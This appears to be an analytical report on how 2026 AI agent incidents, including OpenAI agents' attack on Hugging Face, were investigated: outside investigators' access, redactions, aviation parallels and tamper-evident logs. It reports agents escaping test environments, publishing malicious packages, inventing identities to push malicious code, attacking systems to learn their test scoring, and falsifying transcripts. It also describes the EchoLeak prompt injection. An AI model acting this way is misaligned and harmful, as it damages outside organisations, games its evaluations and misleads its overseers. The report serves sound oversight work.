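This looks like the Pentagon's estimates after Khamisiyah, except that OpenAI had given readers reason to expect the count to rise. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported the company's warning that its review could take months because it was searching about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI was less forthcoming about responsibility. It said that some models, "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied", without saying who should have applied them.

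Mills (2026) had reported a much larger number in *Scoop* on 26 September, citing anonymous sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total included failed attempts and incidents from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

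The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the companies had searched. Mills cites Anthropic's report that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, which would mean 7,500 attempts in 500,000 runs. But Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the model could not complete the task without escaping, so there is no reason to expect the same rate in ordinary work. One incident in the total could be either an organisation whose website an agent had attacked or a test in which a model had failed to escape.

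Outsiders could estimate how complete OpenAI's search was by comparing its list of affected organisations with their own. Suppose OpenAI has identified 100 organisations, outside researchers have independently identified 55, and 50 are on both lists. OpenAI has then found about 91% of the outsiders' cases, which suggests a true total of around 110. If only 20 are on both lists, the share falls to about 36% and the estimated total rises to around 275. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here it would probably give too low a figure, because attacks that left obvious traces are more likely to be on both lists. A trusted third party could compare the lists privately, so OpenAI would not need to publish its own.

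### Anthropic and the UK institute report on themselves

Anthropic was the first to disclose its own incidents, and two of the three victims in its July account had not noticed the break-ins. The main omission from that account was a fourth incident, which the company added in September.

*Deviant Machines*, an analysis by two Georgetown University scholars (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), reports that all four incidents took place in exercises where a model hunts for hidden pieces of text on practice machines. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which could have led them to mistake real systems for practice ones. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers.

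The package is the easiest part of this account for outsiders to check, because sites that distribute software normally keep their own records of uploads. The explanation of why the models kept going is much harder to check. Anthropic described some of their behaviour as recklessness and some as "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat these labels as names for patterns and separate the evidence that an agent acted from the evidence about why. That is a sensible precaution with any developer's account, because a victim's logs can confirm an intrusion but only the developer's transcripts can show how the model interpreted its instructions.

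Unusually, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting on other companies' models in tests it had designed. It ran the tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between 25 and 28 July, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, agents invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

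The institute gave both the number of bad runs and the total, which is more useful than a count alone. Ten of the 122 runs were bad, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, and that rate applies only to these tests and these two models.

A body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour has little reason to hide what it finds, and it might even gain from finding more. It has a stronger motive to play down its own mistakes, such as letting agents reach a real maintainer who had not agreed to take part. The institute's account of its own precautions therefore deserves the most scrutiny. The maintainer could contradict the institute on what the agents did, since the agents addressed their messages and proposed code to a real project. But only the institute has records of its decision to leave the internet connected and of any warnings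 its staff gave about it.

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from the published record, and they point out that what entered that record depended on disclosure. The record therefore doesn't show which organisation has the worst-behaved agents. OpenAI appears in it often partly because its agents left messages on public websites, where strangers could find them.

### The charge of exaggeration

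Critics accused OpenAI of saying too little about the wiki. Anthropic had faced the opposite criticism over its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Yann LeCun questioned the company's motives. Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files. Security firms often publish these so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic did not name the targets either. Readers therefore had no logs to compare with its account and could not ask the victims about it.

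Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of them could therefore check its claims, but the public could not. A company can have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as to avoid warning the attackers while an investigation continues. Victims may also have asked for anonymity. But without that evidence, a sceptic could still reasonably regard the report as the word of a company that sells both the model and its safeguards.

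The report contains mixed evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerated the attack. Within a day, Anthropic corrected a claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error had made the attack sound much more dramatic, but a single error of this kind is as likely to be careless as deliberate. Anthropic also wrote that Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers and had sometimes made up data, which a company using the attack to advertise its model would have had little reason to include.

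The Hugging Face notice of July 2026 removed one reason to doubt Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, the belief that no model could run most of an attack by itself. Before any developer had taken responsibility, Hugging Face reported that AI agents had carried out an attack on it from start to finish, and it had no AI model of its own to promote in the affair. The notice does not confirm that the 2025 campaign happened as Anthropic described it.

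The suspicion of exaggeration also applies to OpenAI's account of July. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. Asked about this, Chen called it "a combination" of fast-improving models and things the company could have done better. The technical report supports both parts of his answer. Many of OpenAI's test agents shared a single set of credentials for the package server, and agents later took over a machine through a flaw in Linux that was already public. Exploiting these weaknesses did not require an exceptionally capable model. But the report also says the agents discovered several previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software. A sceptic would suspect that this claim is advertising, but OpenAI could not safely have invented it, because JFrog had to reproduce the flaws in order to fix them.

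## Letting outside investigators in, and on what terms

JFrog could check part of OpenAI's account because the flaws were in JFrog's own software. But the transcripts were on OpenAI's servers, so nobody outside the company could check what the agents had been trying to achieve. On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting responsibility, OpenAI let three outsiders read the transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

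The terms of third-party access determine who investigates, who pays, which records, staff and models the investigators can reach, what they may publish, and whether they may tell readers that the company removed something. A company can be generous with one term and use another to keep investigators away from whatever would embarrass it most.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues originally planned two days on site. In a private report after that visit, they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them, and the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August to go through it. In a second private report, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI then hosted them for two more days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

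By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was automatically scored. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

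The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third one, the investigators thought a term they kept seeing on the message board referred to a phase of some joint project. It was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. A report written after the planned two days could easily have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because each would have had to read more than 70 very long ones a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of the transcripts, or 26 of them, and an AI reader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would flag about 62 transcripts, including 38 false alarms, and the estimated rate would be more than double the true one. Investigators can correct for this by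 reading a random sample themselves. The problem is much smaller for common behaviour, so the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack is more reliable than a count of anything rare. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI's staff collected the data, so the investigators had to rely on the company's unchecked assurances about how complete it was. They knew that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. Even an honest company can be wrong about completeness, as Anthropic was when its July search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff found it while gathering transcripts for METR, so the outside review helped before METR had read any of them.

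### The dates and questions left out

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry had seven questions to answer about what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI ran its own investigation, or its planned fixes. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. The report drew on their work, but they did not see it before publication.

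The start date excluded the warning signs in late May and almost all of the activity on the German wiki. The end date excluded the week in which Hugging Face reported the attack and OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Readers of the inquiry could therefore learn a lot about the models but very little about the managers.

The three investigators had six days, so they had to leave most things out, and it was sensible to concentrate on the models' behaviour. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and a casual reader could take each report as confirmation of the other. Wijk and colleagues stated plainly that they had not confirmed OpenAI's version, although news stories often omit such statements.

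Investigators can't always know in advance which dates matter. If the evidence points to other dates, they need to be able to ask for more and to tell readers when the company refuses. Transluce, the research lab that searched urlquery.net for traces of OpenAI's agents, has obtained something close to this for a six-week assessment at OpenAI that begins in December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

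### Records, staff and models

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI ran in the July tests, was much more limited. METR evaluated the model before its release under a confidentiality agreement and published a summary on 26 June, according to METR's list of its own work. When an evaluator works under such an agreement, readers often can't tell whether it found nothing on some point or found something it could not publish. Sato, who answered readers' questions for METR, said the published version of an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5, left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato also said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions, and that the evaluation was not meant as formal oversight.

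Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety research lab, has a stake in this because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Its argument also doesn't fully fit the incident, since METR had already done its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI started the July tests. But an evaluator who tested one agent at a time would probably have missed what happened when more than a thousand of them found one another.

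Embedded evaluators can see more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

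Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

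Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

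An assessor can study a model's behaviour quite well from transcripts and tests, but it needs access to internal messages, including Slack and email, to find out whether somebody warned a manager and what the manager replied. Without that access, an assessor could have found the emails that warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack only if an employee had handed them over.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule makes some sense, since people misremember things and repeat gossip. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed the allegation against itself or Apollo found a record of it, quite possibly in the messages it can't read. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this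 limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what.

### Who picks the investigator, and who pays

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen these people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary reasons to vet visitors, but a company could also use this power to keep out people who ask awkward questions.

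Suppose there is a 20% chance that an incident was serious. A tough investigator would wrongly call a serious incident minor 10% of the time, and a gentle investigator would do so 50% of the time. Both would always recognise a minor incident. If the tough investigator reports that the incident was minor, the chance that it was serious falls to about 2%. If the gentle investigator reports the same, it falls only to about 11%. If the company chose the investigator and readers know nothing else about them, readers should lean towards the 11% figure.

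The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment from OpenAI for the August inquiry, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the transcripts. METR has other funding, with donors having committed around $71 million in the six months to August. However, it depends on the companies for access, which donors' money can't replace.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

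Few investigators would volunteer such an admission, and it makes their factual claims easier to believe. It also helps readers see where to be careful. Investigators anxious to be invited back are unlikely to make up a figure for the number of agents, but they may well choose a milder word or give a criticism one sentence rather than a paragraph. One of their motives is public-spirited, because the public would know less about the next accident if companies stopped inviting anyone, but that motive puts the same pressure on the wording.

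*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

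The objection that outside investigators lack authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish its criticisms and hope that somebody acts on them. The objection about social ties is weaker than it looks, because most people who understand these models well enough to investigate them have worked or socialised with the people who build them. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company, but this rule doesn't cover friendships. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

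The numbers support Gyges on staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment at Anthropic that took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The same autumn, METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested a new Claude model before its release, and helped stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks on the stress test and found several new weaknesses, so a small team can do useful work. But when one nonprofit does so much of the checking at rival companies, any kind of problem it tends to miss will be missing from all of its reports.

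### Removing evidence, and saying so

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' public report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The company also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. It commented on the draft too, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Those changes aren't marked, so readers can't see where OpenAI's comments softened the wording.

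The report opened with a redaction statement saying that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The public can't verify this for itself, but it can hear from somebody who has seen the missing passages.

A statement like this would be weak evidence if METR always gave the same one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has almost the same reassuring wording. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says that METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's willingness to say this about Anthropic makes its more reassuring statements about other reports more credible.

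Redaction statements cover only what was important to the investigators' conclusions, and the investigation's scope determines what those conclusions are about. If OpenAI had removed a remark about who approved the July tests, that remark might not have mattered to any conclusion about the agents' behaviour, in which case the statement at the top of the August report would still have been true.

Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR said much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers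 might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot check. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The terms Anthropic announced in October are better than the ones behind the November report. The company can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November report, Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, perhaps because that work had started in August. METR (2026) had already commented on some redactions in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, where it assessed how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

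Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under an unusually broad restriction in its terms with OpenAI, it can't publish any results about such models. An unreleased internal model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found another such model preparing a similar attack, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. Apollo's terms are better on one point, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly an essential part of the agreement.

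Companies can also delay a finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that somebody could exploit the next day, but the need for time to fix problems is a poor reason to hold back a finding about a decision that managers made in May, since no repair can change it.

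### The companies' case for redaction

Anthropic has made the fullest public argument for showing outside evaluators material it doesn't publish. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

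In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because that information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

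The argument about other developers has some merit. Anthropic has urged the industry to slow down, so it would be odd for it to publish instructions for going faster. Secrets can also leak through evaluators, because each outside group that holds them gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

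These reasons weigh more heavily against publishing the evidence than against letting a second expert read it. Anthropic has already shown the material to METR. It could also show it to a specialist whom both sides accept, perhaps from the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic. That person could tell the committee whether METR's summary was fair. The committee still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on METR's reading alone.

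METR's access was also useful despite the redactions. Anthropic's public risk report for August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The public sentence was defensible but left out most of this doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would not have heard about that disagreement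 if METR had seen only the published report.

One complaint about the same August report came from Anthropic's own model, Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Claude reviewed one section in 24 minutes, beginning with a note about its own conflict of interest. Anthropic had redacted one incident entirely, and Claude rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. It suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A company's own model is far from an independent investigator, but the suggestion is a good one, because companies can often leave out the technical details of an incident and still describe what went wrong.

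The commercial argument for secrecy is also much weaker for accidents than for research speed. A rival could profit from knowing how Anthropic trains its models but would gain nothing from knowing which day an OpenAI employee noticed an alert. Companies may still want to hide the date because victims could use it in court, but they should have to state that reason instead of a commercial one.

### How air accident investigators work

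Aviation settled most of these questions decades ago. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of rules from the UN agency ICAO, makes the country where an airliner crashes responsible for investigating. Its investigators must be independent and have unrestricted access to the evidence. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They must publish a final report, within a year if possible, and if they need longer, they must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash.

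In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the collisions of the McCain and the Fitzgerald, does this work. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can inspect property, copy records and issue subpoenas. The manufacturer and the airline take part in its aircraft investigations, because few people know an aircraft better than the engineers who designed it. But they don't analyse the evidence for the board or decide the cause.

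| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Transluce at OpenAI, from December | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets the investigators in | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, which approves each person | Federal law |
| What they can see | Data that OpenAI collected for them | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected tests, transcripts and models | Whatever the inquiry needs, by subpoena if necessary |
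| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Nothing, though it can object |

The NTSB also withholds some information. It publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio, and people suing over a crash can't use its reports as evidence. It normally protects trade secrets, but US law lets it publish one to protect health and safety after notifying the owner and hearing any objection. The board decides whether to publish, whereas in the AI arrangements the inspected company has usually decided.

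The two systems also treat a company's comments on a draft differently. Under Annex 13, countries with a stake in an inquiry, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, have 60 days to comment on the draft. If the investigators don't adopt a comment, the country can have it appended to the report. Wijk and colleagues could similarly have printed OpenAI's remarks on emphasis and tone at the end of their report and let readers judge them.

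The balance of power between investigator and company is also reversed in AI. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters non-public details of the inquiry into a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight. In response, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. An AI evaluator that annoyed a developer would more likely lose its own access.

The aviation model has drawbacks. The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its findings, while METR and Redwood published theirs 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The NTSB also can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. An AI accident board would need more cooperation than a subpoena can easily produce. Crash investigators can take a broken part to a laboratory of their choice, but to rerun an agent, AI investigators need the developer's model, its computers and somebody who knows how the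 test worked. The August inquiry depended on busy OpenAI staff making time to answer questions.

### Grading the depth of an audit

Even without such a board, readers could learn how deeply an outsider has looked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Towards the top, they rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

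The scale is for audits of a company's safety claims rather than inquiries into accidents, but the August inquiry would rank near the bottom of it. The inquiry was short, covered one incident, and took OpenAI's word on some points. The investigators never suggested otherwise. METR has been cautious for years about labels such as "audit", and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

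A published grade could mislead people too. An investigator might have deep access to the training records and none to the messages between managers, and a single number would hide the difference. A company could also advertise a high grade for an audit that covered only its safest product. The grade would need to come with the list of terms, including the requests the company refused.

The higher levels would also be hard to staff. Anthropic's arrangement occupies six METR researchers and Apollo's occupies six more for four months, and neither is close to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. If several developers asked for such checking at once, they would compete for the same few specialists, many of whom could earn far more working for the companies they inspect.

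## Records that outsiders can check, and corrections they can see

Even a well-staffed team of outside assessors can examine only the records that exist, and the organisation under inspection usually holds them. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing all 269 people aboard, the best evidence of what had happened stayed with the Soviet Union, and then Russia, for almost ten years.

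### The recorders from Flight 007

According to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993), a Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul had strayed 360 miles off course when Soviet forces shot it down. Soviet officials took five days to admit shooting it down. They said it had been spying, had flown without lights, and had ignored radio calls and warning shots. A few days later, the chief of the Soviet General Staff said they did not know where it had fallen. Soviet crews then secretly recovered the flight recorders from the sea. The UN aviation agency, ICAO, investigated that year without the recorders and could only suggest possible reasons why the airliner had been so far off course.

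*The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a review of the Soviet archives on the case, was itself marked top secret, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later released the recorders. According to ICAO, its council decided in December 1992 to complete its inquiry and asked for all relevant materials, including "the original tapes". ICAO's secretary general presented the *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (ICAO, 1993) the following May.

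The recorders largely settled why the plane was off course. The autopilot had held a constant heading since soon after take-off instead of following the planned route, and the cockpit recording indicated that the crew had not noticed. An ordinary navigation error explains both well.

The fighter pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, told a Russian newspaper in 1991 that the official claims about lights, warning shots and radio contact were lies. The cockpit tape could have helped test the radio claim in 1983, but the government that made the claim had the tape. The second inquiry also corrected Osipovich's belief that a missile had taken off half of the airliner's left wing, because the crew was still using a radio with its aerial in the left wing tip about a minute after the missiles exploded.

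A party that keeps a record for ten years has time to alter it, and copies are easier to edit than originals. Investigators could check for alterations by comparing the cockpit tape with the crew's last radio calls, which controllers in Tokyo had received. Similarly, an AI developer's records are more trustworthy if someone else holds records of the same events.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had two sets of logs from an attack by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI could not have edited either. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation. While fighting off the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched them against its own platform's logs. The logs showed which commands the agents had run. To study the agents' reasoning, though,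 Wijk and colleagues still had to rely on data that OpenAI had collected for them.

### What an AI incident record should contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work out which records an investigator needs from the possible causes of a failure, which leave evidence in different places. An agent can fail because of how its developer built it, because of the task, tools and information it had at the time, or because it misread or mishandled them.

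Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported to the company. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Nobody could tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft would need a different remedy in each case, so outsiders would need the transcript to judge its repair.

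The table combines the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend with others from Sidhu and colleagues, who pay more attention to the organisation around the model.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update introduced the fault, and how to repeat the run |
| Instructions from the developer and the user | Whether somebody asked for the behaviour or forgot to state a limit |
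| Transcript | What the agent had seen and considered before it acted |
| Tool use, including errors | What the agent did to other systems |
| Permissions | What the agent could have done, and who allowed it |
| Monitoring alerts, including suppressed ones | When the organisation first had a warning |
| Staff decisions, with times | Who saw the warning and what they chose to do |

Of these records, the transcript reveals the most about the agent's behaviour, but Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. The last two rows matter most for the questions that companies have been slowest to answer. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop, a useful record would have included the alert, the name of the person who assessed it, the reason for continuing and the time of each step.

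Those times need to come from one clock, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) recommends for agents' actions and network events. If the alert system's clock is five minutes ahead of the approval log's, a manager who approved a test two minutes after an alert will appear to have approved it three minutes before the alert.

Engineers may write less frankly if they expect a court to read their reasons. A short entry written at the time ("saw alert, judged it part of the test, continued") is still better evidence than what the engineer remembers two months later, and it can protect an engineer who made a reasonable decision.

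The forms that outsiders use to report problems would not fill these gaps. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model's version and whether the person had reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name. Members of the public often don't know the version anyway, so the developer has to keep that information itself.

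### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to store customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if the company detected a breach of its rules. Some approved business customers could arrange for the company to store nothing.

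An extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the default period runs out. In 2026, people often noticed months later. Anthropic found its January incident in August, about seven months later. Transluce published evidence of agents' 6 March activity 201 days after it happened, and had also found simpler attempts from the previous November. A rule of deleting everything after 30 days would have destroyed the developers' records of all these cases, and a one-year rule would have saved them with only a couple of months to spare.

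The main arguments for early deletion are privacy and cost. Privacy is a strong reason to delete customers' conversations, which may contain medical or financial details. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers have recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. But many of the 2026 incidents happened in the developers' own tests, where there was usually no customer to protect. Developers could therefore keep test records for several years and customers' records for much less time. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has risky tools or tasks, even if nothing has gone wrong.

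For the largest companies, cost is a weaker argument against keeping data. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data in the autumn. If archival storage costs $1 per terabyte a month, keeping it would cost about $50,000 a month. Searching it would cost far more, but a company can search the data later only if it has kept it.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Sidhu and colleagues also recommend that organisations store logs in a tamper-evident form, which makes unauthorised changes detectable. The holder can still change an entry, but other people can find out.

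The method starts with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. If someone changes "27 June" to "28 June" in a log entry, the entry's hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different entry with the same hash.

The software then chains the entries by calculating each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so a change to entry 500 also changes the hash of every later entry. Chaining is not enough by itself, because a company that holds the whole log could alter entry 500 and recalculate all the later hashes in moments.

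The company therefore has to give the latest hash to people it does not control. It could send the hash to a regulator every hour or print it in a newspaper. The hash reveals essentially nothing about the contents of the log, but if the company later alters an old entry, its log will no longer produce the hash that those people recorded.

Outsiders then need a way to check a single entry without reading the rest of the log. With a simple chain, an investigator checking an entry halfway through a log of a million would have to work through the hashes of about 500,000 later entries in order, or 16 megabytes of data. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, is much more efficient. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains. The company publishes that final hash, called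 the root.

Suppose a company's log for 27 June has a million entries, including a security alert, and the company publishes the log's root at midnight. In September, an investigator asks for the alert. The company hands over the entry and 20 hashes. The investigator hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes the pair, then does the same with that result and the second hash, and so on. If the twentieth step produces the root published in June, the alert was in the log that night and nobody has changed it since.

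Twenty hashes are enough because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, and halving a million 20 times leaves one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. The investigator learns nothing useful from it about the other 999,999 entries. A log of a billion entries would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

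The company should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a very short entry and check the guess against its hash. It should publish each root where everyone sees the same one, so that it can't show a regulator one version of the log and a journalist another. It should also publish roots often, because staff can still rewrite any entry made since the last one.

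The method can also reduce the conflict between checking and privacy. If a company has to delete a customer's conversation, it can keep the hash. Outsiders can no longer find out what the entry contained, but they can still see that it existed and that the company cannot replace it with a more flattering one.

### False entries and missing ones

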